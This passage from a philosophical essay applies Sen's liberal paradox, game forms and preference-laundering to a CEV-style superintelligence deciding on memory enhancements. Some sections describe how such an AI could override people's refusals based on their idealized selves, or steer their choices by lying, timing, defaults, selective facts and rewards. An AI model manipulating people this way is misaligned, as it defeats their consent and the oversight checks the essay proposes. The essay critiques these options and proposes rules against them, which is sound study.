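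The objection is stronger in the other version of the enhancement case, in which Ada and Ben each only want to refuse. The rule counts both refusals as waived, so the AI changes both people's memories although neither has agreed to it and each would rather be left alone.

A defender can reply that both of them prefer this result to the one in which neither has the enhancement, so protecting them from it would deny them something they both want. Gibbard appeals to a tradition of free contract in which a person's rights are "his to use or bargain away as he sees fit". This is a good reason to let people make the bargain, but a much weaker reason to impose its result on people who have not made it, since "as he sees fit" leaves the decision with the person who holds the right.

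### Exchanging rights by contract

An actual contract would meet this objection. In *The Libertarian resolution of the Paretian liberal paradox* (1987), Harel and Nitzan proposed that people should be able to exchange their rights with each other. Ada would receive the right to decide whether Ben has the enhancement, and Ben would receive the right to decide whether Ada does.

After this exchange, Ben's preferences settle the choices about Ada's memory, so *a* beats *c* and *d* beats *b*. Ada's preferences settle the choices about Ben's, so *a* beats *d* and *c* beats *b*. Both still prefer *a* to *b*, so *a* now beats every other state and there is no cycle. The exchange also solves the case in which each only wants to refuse, and there it leads to *d*. It doesn't solve the problem for Ruth and Tom. If Tom controls Ruth's walls and Ruth controls his, he keeps making them differ and she keeps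 making them match, so they cycle through the same four states in the opposite direction. No state is better for both of them than another, so no trade would benefit them both.

It is doubtful that this kind of exchange protects liberty. Ben would control Ada's memory even if her reasons for the bargain later disappeared, and she would need his permission to refuse. Ada would give up less by making a promise about one particular outcome. For example, she could promise to accept the enhancement if Ben promises to do without it.

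Promises are hard to rely on here because Ada and Ben each gain by breaking theirs. Ada does better by declining whether Ben keeps his word (she gets *c* instead of *a*) or breaks it (she gets *b* instead of *d*). The same is true for Ben. If both break their promises, they end up at *b*, which they both like less than *a*. Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma, and the economist Ben Fine pointed out its resemblance to Sen's problem.

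Suzumura considered whether foresight could make such a bargain hold. If Ada can predict that Ben will respond to her refusal by taking the enhancement himself, she may see that refusing leads to *b* and decide to keep her word. In his analysis, both *a* and *b* can be stable when each person predicts the other, and everyone prefers *a* to *b*. But foresight cannot settle the quarrel over matching walls. Gekker (1990), in *On the meta-strategic inconsistency of a Paretian liberal*, showed that it also fails to resolve Sen's problem if both people predict each other completely and symmetrically.

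Somebody may therefore have to enforce the contract. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a discussion on the blog Crooked Timber, describes what this could involve if Prude agrees to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and Lewd agrees not to. If Lewd picks up the book a week later, the state orders him to pay Prude a penalty. If he won't pay, it imprisons him, and if he resists, it may eventually kill him. Enforcing Prude's side of the bargain is just as awkward, because somebody would have to check that he was reading the book and not just turning the pages. Enforcement would involve other people in choices that a protected sphere was meant to keep them out of.

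Supporters of free contract can answer that every contract needs enforcement, and that a borrower who must repay a loan has not lost their liberty, since they agreed to repay it. But a court can enforce a loan by taking money, whereas this contract concerns what a man reads in private. If the court only makes him pay compensation for breaking it, he can still choose what to read, and may well pay to get out of the contract. To make him perform it, the court would have to control his reading.

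The appeal to free contract also depends on distinguishing voluntary agreement from coercion. Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, points out that economists have said little about where the line lies, although much of economics assumes the principle of free contract. He also argues that overriding the principle can be justified within a Paretian framework. If he is right, someone who cares only about people's preferences need not enforce every contract two people want to make.

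### Deals that a superintelligence could make

Some of these difficulties are practical, and a superintelligence could remove them. Gibbard's rule requires people to know everyone else's rankings and trace every chain that their claims might set off. An AI that has already worked out the rankings could do this for everyone. It could also prevent bluffing. Even if Ben did not care about having the enhancement himself, he might threaten to take it so that Ada would accept hers. An AI that knew his ranking would see that he had no claim to *b* over *c*, and Ada would have no reason to give way.

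Enforcement would also be easier because the AI supplies the enhancement. It can hold Ben to his promise by not giving him one, without fines or prisons, and it could give Ada hers as soon as they both agree, before she can back out. This deals with the incentive to cheat, but enforcement can still do harm. If Ada agrees in the morning and refuses in the afternoon, the AI has to either let the deal collapse or alter her memory while she objects, and being able to do that efficiently doesn't justify doing it.

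A harder problem is that the rankings belong to Ada's and Ben's idealized selves. Suppose the actual Ada cares only about her own memory and does not want it enhanced, while the actual Ben cares only about his and wants it enhanced. Both would then be happiest with *b*, where Ben has the enhancement and Ada does not. Their idealized selves also care about each other's memories, and make the deal that leads to *a*. Although the actual Ada and Ben both prefer *b* to *a*, the AI would then enhance Ada against her wishes and refuse Ben the enhancement he wants, in exchange for benefits that only their idealized selves value.

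Good judgment alone doesn't give anyone the authority to bind another person, so a defender can't justify letting Ada's idealized self bargain for her by saying that it understands her interests better than she does. A lawyer who knows exactly what settlement a client should accept still needs the client's permission to accept it. Ada has given no such permission. The fact that she would have agreed to the deal with more knowledge may be good evidence that it is worth offering to her, but it doesn't mean that she has agreed.

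The AI could therefore explain the deal to Ada and ask whether she accepts. If she does, or if she authorizes the AI to make such bargains for her in future, she has actually given a waiver. But an AI that can predict her response to every possible explanation could probably find one that gets her to agree, which makes Basu's question about what counts as voluntary difficult to answer. If she hears a fair explanation and still refuses, she has given no waiver, and choosing *a* would override her refusal just as it did before anyone proposed a deal.

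## The view that a right is a permitted action, not control over a social ranking

Ada can refuse the memory enhancement without anybody consulting a combined ranking. If she says no, the AI leaves her memory alone. Several economists and philosophers think her right consists only of being allowed to act in certain ways without interference from other people. On this view, whatever results from everyone's actions is consistent with her right, even if she would have preferred another result.

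If they are correct, Sen's minimal liberalism misdescribes an opt-out. The AI would owe Ada and Ben each a free choice, but not a particular ranking of complete social states.

### Rights as game forms

A game form specifies what each person may do and which outcome each combination of actions produces, but not anyone's preferences. The rules of chess are a game form because they fix the legal moves and the result of each sequence of moves without assuming that either player wants to win. Adding the players' preferences turns a game form into a game, and we can then try to predict how people will play it.

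Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura argued in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992) that game forms describe rights better than decisiveness does. They found the idea in the work of the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, before any social ranking applies. They credited the first formal versions to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors (1981) and the economist Robert Sugden, in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985).

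Their own example is a party. The host may invite a guest or not. An invited guest may attend or stay home, and an uninvited guest must stay home. Forcing one's way in with a gun is not a permitted action, though the rules could instead list it as possible and attach a prison sentence to it. A right therefore consists of its holder's freedom to choose among the permitted actions and everyone else's duty to keep to theirs.

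In the enhancement case, Ada and Ben may each accept or decline. If Ada declines, the outcome will be *b*, where only Ben has the enhancement, or *c*, where neither does. If she accepts, it will be *a*, where only she has it, or *d*, where both do. Gärdenfors described rights as powers like these to restrict the outcome to a certain set. Ada has no power to choose between *a* and *c*, because either can happen only if Ben declines. But Sen's condition would make her decisive over exactly those two states.

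### The shirt example

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura's main argument against Sen's condition concerns two people who each own a white shirt and a blue one. Person 1 likes the two of them to wear the same color, and person 2 likes them to wear different colors. Neither knows what the other wants or will wear. The table shows how each person scores the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with person 1's score first.

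| | Person 2 wears white | Person 2 wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 wears white | *ww*: 4, 2 | *wb*: 1, 3 |
| Person 1 wears blue | *bw*: 2, 4 | *bb*: 3, 1 |

Suppose that both people guard against their worst outcome. Person 1 wears blue, because white could lead to *wb*, the worst of the four outcomes for person 1, while the worst that blue could lead to is *bw*. Person 2 wears white, because blue could lead to *bb*, while the worst that white could lead to is *ww*. The result is *bw*.

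Person 1 prefers *ww* to *bw*, and the two differ only in person 1's own shirt. If person 1 is decisive over that pair, *bw* must not come about while *ww* is available, so by Sen's condition the result violates person 1's right. Yet person 1 could have worn either shirt and chose the blue one without interference. Person 1 may have guessed badly, but that doesn't violate anyone's rights. The argument doesn't depend on people being so cautious, because the example's details can be changed to produce the same clash for any other rule of choice under uncertainty.

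Strengthening the guarantee makes the problem worse. Suppose person 1 is also decisive over *bb* and *wb*, since these too differ only in person 1's shirt. Given person 1's ranking, this rules out both *bw* and *wb*. Person 1 would then have the power to make the two shirts match, which nobody means when they say that people may choose their own clothes. If person 2 has the same guarantee, every outcome violates somebody's right, as in the quarrel over matching walls. Game forms avoid this contradiction because each combination of shirts produces an outcome.

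The clash arises because a shirt settles only part of the outcome. If person 2 owned nothing but a white shirt and person 1 knew it, choosing a shirt would amount to choosing between *ww* and *bw*, and person 1 would wear white. Ignorance brings the clash back. Suppose person 2's blue shirt is at the laundry and person 1 has not heard. Person 1 may still wear blue out of caution and end up with *bw*, although *ww* was the only alternative. (Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura make this point with *wb* and *bb* instead, but there the cautious choice leads to *bb*, which person 1 prefers, so the example needs the other pair.)

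They also say that Sen's condition is safe when a person's preference among their own actions doesn't depend on what those actions leave open. They think this requirement is strict and that many important cases fail it. Ada and Ben meet it because their preferences about their own memories are unconditional. The shirt example is good evidence that decisiveness is the wrong general account of a right, but it is no reason to think that decisiveness gives the wrong result for Ada and Ben.

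### Sen's reply

Sen replied in 1983 that liberty depends on more than who does the choosing. For example, doctors might withhold a treatment because their unconscious patient would have refused it, even though they think this lowers the chance of recovery. The doctors seem to have served the patient's liberty, although the patient performed no action. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, agrees with Sen about such cases but adds that people must get what they prefer because they prefer it, not by chance.

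Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura accept part of this. A Hindu may have a right to be cremated according to Hindu rites but cannot carry it out in person, so they would let someone else act for the holder of a right, following the choice the holder would have made. But they also describe rights that do not depend on preferences at all. Suppose a man wants to become a martyr and would be glad if the government executed him for being a Hindu. A government that did so to oblige him would still violate his right against persecution, because that right restricts what the government may do regardless of what he wants.

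Sugden argued that Sen's reply fails as a defence of the theorem, which in his view rests on a misleading characterization of liberty. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, describe the alternative in more detail. They treat a right as a condition that a decision procedure may or may not satisfy, and they specify the procedure without reference to the players' preferences. Rights can still concern what people get. A right to freedom from hunger, for example, can be a power to ensure that one is not hungry. A patient who leaves written instructions exercises a similar power, but a patient who has left none is harder to fit into a theory of permitted actions.

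Sen and Sugden's disagreement has continued in other forms. According to Erasmo and Santori (2025), in *What should a liberal economist (not) do?*, both want an alternative to judging policies only by welfare. But Sugden considers his own criterion procedural and anti-paternalistic, and he seems to find Sen's later work on capabilities inadvertently paternalistic.

An AI that acts on people's preferences resembles Sen's doctors, except that most of the people it acts for can answer questions. When someone cannot answer, following the answer they would have given is probably the best way to respect their liberty, but it is a poorer substitute when they can. Sen noticed this difference. Someone who always chooses vegetarian food gets the same dinner if others serve it without offering a choice, but the missing choice does seem to matter to their rights. Both sides could therefore agree that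 the AI should ask Ada and not only predict her answer.

### Ada and Ben as a game

Suppose the AI does ask, and carries out both answers. The table gives the scores from the original example, with Ada's first.

| | Ben accepts | Ben declines |
|---|---|---|
| Ada accepts | *d*: 1, 4 | *a*: 3, 3 |
| Ada declines | *b*: 2, 2 | *c*: 4, 1 |

Ada does best to decline and Ben does best to accept, whatever the other does, so each would gain by breaking a promise to do otherwise. The result is *b*, although both prefer *a*.

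Suzumura gives a game with the same structure, in which Prude and Lewd each own a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd reads his and Prude leaves his alone, although both would prefer the reverse. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura believed that Sen's problem "persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights", and they never offered game forms as a solution to it.

When rights meant decisiveness, each of the four states broke one of the AI's commitments, and only unanimous preference ruled out *b*. On the game-form view, the AI can leave Ada and Ben free and reach *b* without violating anyone's right. But it can't also promise that the result will never be one that everybody likes less than another available state. That may satisfy someone who cares only about rights, but it is a problem for the designers of an AI that is supposed to act on what people agree on, because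 at *b* the AI fails to bring about something that both people firmly prefer.

Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, distinguished several senses in which rights and the Pareto principle can conflict when rights are modelled as game forms. An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. An outcome is inefficient if another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. The strong version of the paradox occurs if every equilibrium is inefficient for some profile of preferences, and the weak version occurs if at least one is. The game above has the strong version, because its only equilibrium, *b*, is inefficient.

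Better rules can avoid the strong version. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008) show in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* that some game form gives everyone the power to exclude at least one outcome and has at least one efficient equilibrium for every preference profile. They also report Bezalel Peleg's 1998 proof that the weak version is unavoidable, because an inefficient equilibrium exists for some profile whenever at least two people each have some power to exclude outcomes.

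A small change to Ada and Ben's game illustrates both results. Suppose the AI lets each of them give a conditional answer as well as a plain yes or no. Ada may say that she will accept if Ben goes without and decline otherwise. Ben may say that he will go without if Ada accepts and accept otherwise. If both give the conditional answer, the outcome under the rules is *a*.

Neither of them then gains by changing only their own answer. If Ada switches to a plain refusal, Ben's condition fails, he takes the enhancement and she gets *b* instead of *a*. If Ben switches to a plain acceptance, Ada's condition fails and he also gets *b*. The conditional answers serve the same purpose as a contract, but neither person has to trust the other. Both also keep their powers, since Ada can still refuse outright and Ben can still accept outright, whatever the other says.

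But the better rules don't guarantee *a*, they only make it possible, because *b* is also an equilibrium of the new game. If Ada refuses outright and Ben accepts outright, neither can do better by changing only their own answer.

### How people could choose the rules

Ada and Ben can give conditional answers only if someone has written the rules to allow them. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura set aside how a society decides which actions to permit. Sen focused on this omission in 1992, in a passage that Suzumura and Yoshihara quote. He warned against being "too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'" and wanted to examine their content and the reasons for it.

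Suzumura and Yoshihara's example is a train compartment with a smoker and a non-smoker. Under one game form, the smoker may smoke and the non-smoker may leave. Under another, the smoker may smoke only with the non-smoker's permission. The smoker most wants to smoke alone, but prefers smoking in company to not smoking. The non-smoker most wants to sit in clean air, but prefers leaving to sitting in smoke. Under the first game form, the smoker lights up and the non-smoker leaves. Under the second, the non-smoker refuses permission and both sit in clean air. Both passengers act freely within the rules in each case, but the railway company's choice of rules determines which of them gets what they want.

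In *Individual Rights and Social Evaluations*, Pattanaik and Suzumura proposed that a society choose between such rules based on how people rank pairs, each consisting of an outcome and the procedure that leads to it. To show why the procedure matters, Suzumura gives the example of a father who has to divide a cake among three children. He can cut it into equal pieces himself, or let the children discuss how to divide it, in which case they might also agree on equal pieces. The shares are the same, but only the second procedure gives the children a say, and they may care about that.

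Suzumura shows that we can't avoid Sen's problem by requiring unanimity only on the choice of rules and having people accept whatever the rules produce. In his example, two people can adopt rules under which each chooses a religion and decides whether to read a certain book, or rules under which society chooses one religion for both and each decides only whether to read the book.

The first person cares only about outcomes and would like to be Buddhist himself and the other to be Christian. The second thinks that freedom of religion matters more than any outcome. Both therefore favour the first set of rules, under which each would choose the religion that the first person hoped for. But they disagree about the book much as Prude and Lewd do. Under the rules they agreed on, the first person reads it and the second does not, although both would prefer the reverse.

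People also have to combine their rankings of the rules, which raises Arrow's problem again. Suzumura and Yoshihara first suppose that people are self-interested, meaning that each prefers better outcomes for themselves and, if the outcome is the same, more power. Any method of choosing rules that meets conditions like Arrow's then follows one person's ranking, even if that person wants to be a dictator.

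Suzumura and Yoshihara find a way out if people will always resist losing all their power, whatever outcome they could get in exchange. A non-dictatorial method can then select rules that leave everyone some power and have at least one efficient equilibrium. They stress that design alone cannot achieve this, because it depends on people's attitudes. A superintelligence could probably design the method, but it would still need people who refused to give up the last of their power.

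### An AI that foresees every move

In Suzumura and Yoshihara's model, society chooses the rules before anyone knows how people will rank the outcomes. In their strongest result, which needs further restrictions on people's attitudes, the same rules remain best whatever those rankings turn out to be. An AI that has already worked out everybody's preferences could reverse this order by predicting the outcome of each set of rules and then adopting the rules that produce its target outcome.

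In the shirt example, the AI can determine the outcome by changing only who dresses first. Suppose both people know each other's tastes, and the second to dress sees what the first has chosen. If person 2 dresses first, they expect person 1 to match, so they choose white because they prefer *ww* to *bb*. If person 1 dresses first, they expect person 2 to wear the other colour, so they choose blue because they prefer *bw* to *wb*. Both people have the same two shirts in either case, and nobody stops them from wearing what they like. But by setting the order, the AI has chosen between *ww*, which person 1 likes best, and *bw*, which person 2 likes best.

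McQuillin and Sugden think that game forms contain too much detail to represent rights well. A game form for the right of free contract, for example, would have to specify every offer and counter-offer that a buyer and seller could make, although many ways of haggling are equally consistent with the right. They would prefer a coarser description, which makes sense when nobody is choosing the details to serve a purpose. But when an AI foresees every move, who speaks first can decide the outcome, and a description that omits the order of moves would also omit the AI's influence.

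With Ada and Ben, the order makes no difference, because each has a best answer whatever the other does. To get *a*, which both prefer to *b*, the AI could tell Ada that Ben will decline the enhancement if she accepts and accept if she declines. It could tell Ben that Ada will accept if he declines and decline if he accepts. If they believe this, Ada accepts, Ben declines and the result is *a*. The AI could do this honestly under the rules that allow conditional answers, because its statements could then be true. Under the original rules it would be lying, because Ben would accept and Ada would decline in any case.

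The AI could also steer Ada's choice without lying. It might schedule her enhancement for Friday unless she objects, knowing that she will be too busy to reply. It might ask her on the day she forgets a close friend's birthday, or choose from a thousand true facts about memory the three that will change her mind. In each case Ada can still decline. Bervoets (2006) proposed comparing the freedom that game forms offer by the best or worst outcome a person can reach in each. By either measure, these arrangements would not reduce Ada's freedom, since she can still reach the same outcomes.

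The AI could also put pressure on Ada from outside her protected sphere. McQuillin and Sugden adapt an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek about a mine that is the only employer in town. The owner will hire a worker only if he attends a church the owner approves of. McQuillin and Sugden compare rules that allow this contract with rules that let the worker decide about church whatever job he takes. Under both sets of rules, the worker and the owner can guarantee the same outcomes, separately and together. The worker alone can stay unemployed and attend church or not, the owner alone can refuse to hire him, and together they can bring about any combination of employment and church attendance. But only the second set of rules lets the worker keep his job if he changes his mind about church. An AI that supplied most of what people need could make Ada a similar offer, such as a better house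 if she accepts the enhancement.

### Whether steering respects the opt-out

If the opt-out is only a permission to say yes or no, the AI has respected it in all these cases, including the one where it lies. Few people who wanted an opt-out would accept that. Game-form theorists need not accept it either, because on their view rights also restrict what others may do. They can treat the AI as another player and forbid it from deceiving Ada or rewarding her for accepting. But the idea of a game form does not by itself determine which kinds of influence to forbid, so someone has to add a rule.

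There is a case for steering Ada and Ben towards *a*. Both prefer it to the result of their unassisted choices, and the AI cannot avoid influencing them, because it has to decide when to ask the question, how to word it and what to do about people who do not answer. If it can foresee the effect of every option, it will know where its choice leads, so it might as well choose the one that leaves both of them better off.

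Pettit's account of freedom suggests an answer. He argues that a person is free to choose between two options only if they would get whichever one they preferred. If getting the option they actually prefer were enough, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. Suppose the AI offers a choice only to people it predicts will choose the option its plan requires, and quietly removes the choice from everyone else. Everyone who is offered a choice gets what they choose, but no one has the freedom Pettit describes. Steering produces the same pattern. If the AI would have changed its wording or waited for another day whenever Ada was about to refuse, then its plan determines the result and her answer only carries it out.

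This reply is strongest when the AI can steer people reliably. If an AI could get either answer from Ada by changing its approach, she would have no real choice. A poster that persuades a few more people to accept still leaves most of them able to choose either way.

### What a rule against steering would have to say

An AI could not obey a ban on all influence, so the rule has to concern how it selects its influence. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, distinguish two kinds of restriction. The right to criticize the government forbids officials to do certain things to people as punishment for criticism, so whether an act violates it depends on the motive. The right not to be arrested without a warrant forbids such arrests whatever the motive. A rule against steering would need both kinds of restriction.

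The part about motive could say that when the AI sets the rules, defaults, timing, information or circumstances of a protected choice, it must give no weight to the answer it expects or the answer the aggregate favours. A natural test is whether the AI would have made the same arrangements if its forecast, or the aggregate's preference, had been the opposite. Inspectors could apply this test by giving the AI a reversed forecast and checking whether it changes the wording or date of the choice. The AI could comply more easily by fixing its arrangements before it makes any forecast and using the same ones for everybody who faces the same kind of choice.

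That would not be enough, because an AI could influence people heavily without aiming at any particular answer. If it designed every conversation to be as pleasant as possible, and people found it pleasant to agree, it would collect many acceptances that it had never sought. So the rule should also forbid some things whatever the reason for them:

- The AI must not deceive people about the options or about what others will do.
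- It must not attach rewards or penalties from elsewhere in a person's life to either answer.
- Declining must take no more effort than accepting, and silence must leave the person's body and mind as they are.

The rule would also have to cover the time before the question and influence through other people. An AI that spent ten years making Ada more anxious about forgetting would not need to influence her on the day. Ben might be the best person to persuade her, and the AI might be able to get him to try. The rule should still let the AI answer Ada's questions, correct her mistakes whichever choice they favor, and remind or even nag her if she has asked it to. It will sometimes be hard to distinguish correcting a mistake from choosing persuasive facts. One workable standard is for the AI to give her the facts she asks for and those that everyone facing the same choice receives.

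Pettit thinks people are not really free if they get their way only because someone more powerful happens to be kind, since the kindness could end at any time. An AI that refrains from steering Ada, but could start tomorrow, leaves her in this position. On his view, the AI would have to be unable to set the rule aside, even when it judged that doing so would bring better results.

Keeping the rule would sometimes leave everyone with a worse result. The AI could offer conditional answers to everyone, because it would choose that arrangement for how it works in general, not for its effect on Ada and Ben. If both used it, they would reach *a*. But if Ada preferred to refuse outright, or Ben to accept outright, the likely result would be *b*. The AI would have to let that result stand, even though it knew that both preferred *a* and knew what to say to get them there.

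## The view that idealized people would not have such conflicts

Ada and Ben's conflict comes from what each wants for the other. If full reflection left each content to let the other decide, the AI could give both what they chose, and neither would object to the result. Sen suggested in 1970 that liberty may depend less on rules for social choice than on people who respect each other's personal choices. Idealization might produce such people. Sen's theorem would then still be true, but the AI would never face preferences that cause the conflict.

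### What makes someone a meddler

In 1975 the social choice theorist Julian Blau defined the kind of ranking that causes the conflict, and *On the Consistency of Libertarian Claims* (Suzumura 1978) explains his definition. Someone with such a ranking, a meddler, cares less about their own protected pair of states than about thwarting another person's preference over that person's own pair. Rankings don't measure how strong preferences are, but they allow one kind of comparison. If someone ranks four states in the order *s*, *p*, *q*, *r*, their preference for *s* over *r* must be stronger than their preference for *p* over *q*, because *p* and *q* lie between *s* and *r*.

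Ada and Ben are both meddlers by this test, as are Prude and Lewd. Ada ranks *c* (neither has the enhancement) first, *a* (only she has it) second and *b* (only Ben has it) third, so she minds Ben having it more than she would mind having it herself. Ben cares more about Ada getting it than about getting it himself.

When only two people have protected choices, each over one pair, a conflict requires both of them to be meddlers. Suppose Person 1 chooses *p* over *q*, Person 2 chooses *r* over *s*, and everyone prefers *q* to *r* and *s* to *p*, which completes the cycle. Person 1 must then rank the states *s*, *p*, *q*, *r* from best to worst, and Person 2 must rank them *q*, *r*, *s*, *p*, which are both meddlers' rankings. The argument also works when the two pairs share a state. If either person stopped being a meddler, there would therefore be no conflict, whatever everybody else wanted.

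This fails with three protected people. Suppose Ada and Ben have a friend, Clara. The enhancement works for Ben only if Ada has it, and for Clara only if both Ada and Ben have it. The table scores the four possible states for each person from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Who has the enhancement | Ada | Ben | Clara | The state loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 3 | 2 | 1 | all three (weak Pareto) |
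| only Ada | 1 | 4 | 3 | nobody (Ada's sphere) |
| Ada and Ben | 2 | 1 | 4 | only Ada (Ben's sphere) |
| all three | 4 | 3 | 2 | Ada and Ben (Clara's sphere) |

Every state loses to another, yet nobody is a meddler in Blau's sense. Ben's preference about his own memory is between his first and last choices, so none of his other preferences could be stronger. Ada would like Clara to have the enhancement when Clara would rather decline, but Ada's ranking doesn't show that she cares about this more than about her own memory. The same is true of Clara's wishes for Ada. Besides removing Blau's meddlers, idealization would therefore have to remove some of the preferences that the three friends have about each other's memories.

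### Leaving some preferences out of the count

Several writers have proposed ignoring preferences that have the wrong motive or the wrong object. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) for excluding preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) to counting any "external" preference, meaning one about what other people should get. If such preferences count, a well-liked person benefits from other people's wishes as well as their own, and an unpopular person loses out. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended this kind of screening in *Laundering Preferences* (1986).

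To apply Harsanyi's exclusion, an AI would have to know people's motives, which their rankings do not reveal. In Sen's story, Lewd enjoys the thought of Prude having to read the novel, while in Suzumura's version Lewd wants the novel to educate Prude. His ranking is the same in both, but only Sen's Lewd looks malicious. An AI that could inspect minds could tell these motives apart, but it would find no malice in Ada or Ben, so their cycle would remain.

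Dworkin's broader exclusion would remove the conflict. If the AI ignored what Ada and Ben want for each other, the only remaining preferences would be Ada's not to have the enhancement and Ben's to have it, and *b* would suit them both. But the AI would also be ignoring Ben's kind wish for Ada to have a better memory, which he holds because forgetting distresses her. It is odd for an AI that acts on people's considered wishes to discard one of the better ones.

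These proposals are also rules for whoever counts people's wishes, not predictions about what people would want on reflection. Someone would have to justify such a rule to the people whose wishes it removed, which would be much easier if those people, once idealized, would remove the same wishes themselves.

### Preferences that people do not want counted

In 1976 Sen proposed a solution of this kind, which distinguishes a person's preferences from the preferences they want society to count. Someone may think a neighbour is making a mistake and still not want that opinion to affect what the neighbour is allowed to do.

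In Suzumura's reconstruction, a person who is liberal in Sen's sense starts from everyone's preferences about their own protected spheres. These must be consistent, so that a single ranking of all the states can respect them. The liberal person then asks society to count only those of their own preferences that agree with this ranking. Ada's and Ben's protected preferences put *b* above *c* and *d*, and both of those above *a*, so a liberal Ada would hold back her preference for *a* over *b*. She would still think *a* better, but the AI would no longer have a unanimous preference to act on and could leave each of them to choose. She would give up no control over her own memory, because a liberal never has to hold back a preference about their own sphere.

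Sen proved that one such person is enough to prevent the conflict, even if that person has no stake in the matter. The reason is easiest to see in a variant from Craven's *Liberalism and Individual Preferences* (1982), where liberal people go further and adopt other people's preferences about private matters. If my neighbour would rather read one book than another, I also prefer that they read it. Suppose Clara takes this attitude to everyone's protected choices. Her ranking then includes every protected preference, and it includes every unanimous preference because she is one of the people who share it. A cycle made up of protected and unanimous preferences would therefore make Clara's ranking circular, which is impossible.

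This is the best argument for the view that idealization solves the problem. Nobody has to show that reflection would make all of humanity tolerant. Among several billion idealized people, one thoroughly liberal person would prevent every conflict of Sen's kind, provided that the protected preferences are consistent with each other. (Nobody could defer to both Ruth and Tom about their bedroom walls, because her wish to match and his wish to differ already run in a circle. Suzumura deals with such cases by having the liberal person defer only to unconditional preferences.)

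But one person's restraint is enough to avoid Sen's result only because weak Pareto requires unanimity, which CEV does not. If nearly everyone's idealized volition firmly favoured giving Ada the enhancement and withholding it from Ben, Clara's restraint would barely reduce the coherence of that wish, and the AI would have almost as much reason to override Ada and Ben. CEV would protect them only if enough people held back for the agreement to collapse. The argument therefore answers Sen's theorem much more easily than it answers the problem the theorem raises for CEV.

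Craven accepts a similar consequence of his own account. He thinks that a group keeps its rights only as long as enough people want it to, and he rejects Sen's view that rights survive powerful opposition. He may be right about politics, but people who ask for an opt-out want a guarantee that holds when others do not support them.

Sen's proposal also leaves a choice about which preferences to hold back. Not everyone who wants to be liberal will know what everybody else wants, so Suzumura imagines a well-informed umpire who works out which preferences such a person should hold back. An AI could do this job, but there is not always a single answer. In the earlier bridge example, the umpire is protecting Ruth's and Tom's choices of how to sleep, but deciding whose preference to hold back also decides whether the town gets a bridge. The town has no bridge in *p* and *q*, and has one in *r* and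 *s*. Ruth's choice of how to sleep puts *p* above *q*, and Tom's puts *r* above *s*. Both prefer *q* to *r* and *s* to *p*. If Ruth holds back her preference for *s* over *p*, nothing beats *p*, and the town goes without a bridge. If Tom instead holds back his preference for *q* over *r*, nothing beats *r*, and the town gets one.

### What CEV would filter out

One clause in Yudkowsky's description of CEV resembles Sen's distinction. He wants our volitions "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", meaning that a person's volition should include only the desires they would want it to include. The AI would check whether Fred wants a desire included before it worked out what his volition favours.

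Fred's plan to kill Steve fails this test. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. It predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger even after he stops believing in such beings. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the murder on the basis of Fred's own ideals.

Idealization may remove much ordinary meddling. Yudkowsky thinks people have an evolved tendency to interfere with others "for their own good", and that it is too strong for them to trust. He advises people not to act on a guess about a friend's deeper wishes if the friend would not readily agree with it. Someone who recognized this tendency in themselves might well want an AI to disregard the preferences it produces. CEV also extrapolates people as they would be if they had grown up together for longer, partly to include the social influences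 that make people nicer. Many people who want to correct others might lose interest after living alongside them for a few more decades.

Sen's liberals, however, hold back a preference because it conflicts with another person's protected choice, whereas Yudkowsky's test checks each desire only against its owner's wishes about what to include. At this step, the AI leaves out the murder because Fred rejects hatred, not because Steve has a claim to his own life. If Fred still approved of the killing after full reflection, his desire would pass the test. The clause would therefore amount to Sen's solution only for people who, on reflection, wanted to be liberal.

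Extrapolating people together can also leave them without a consistent set of preferences. Craven gives an example in which one person wants whatever a second person wants, while the second wants the opposite of whatever the first wants. No pair of rankings satisfies them both, so a rule for combining rankings has none to use. He proves that this cannot happen when people's preferences depend on each other only through deference. Spite or a wish to be different can cause it.

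### Whether knowledge would bring agreement

Perhaps better knowledge would make people agree about what is good for each of them, so that they would have no reason to meddle in each other's choices. Greaves and Lederman (2016) examine a view of this kind, held by Harsanyi and Arrow, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another, tastes included. Harsanyi argued that people's preferences differ only because their genes and upbringing differ. He thought that once the description of each option includes those causes, all rational and informed people would rank the options the same way.

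Greaves and Lederman reject this view with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values understanding above high earnings, and Neil values high earnings above understanding. The options can include more than an academic's life or a banker's life. Each can also include a taste for that life and the causes of that taste, such as upbringing. Olga still prefers the academic option and Neil the banking one, because the causes that shaped their original preferences also shape these. Neither has made a mistake that more information would correct. If Olga is fond of Neil, she may still want him to leave the bank, however well she comes to understand him.

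Even complete agreement of this kind would not remove Sen's problem. Later in his paper, Suzumura assumes that everyone makes identical comparisons between being one person in one state and being another person in a different state. For example, they might all agree that Ada is better off in *c* than in *a* and that Ben is better off in *b* than in *c*. But this agreement does not restrict how Ada ranks the states from her own position or how Ben ranks them from his, so every profile is still possible, including the one that causes the cycle.

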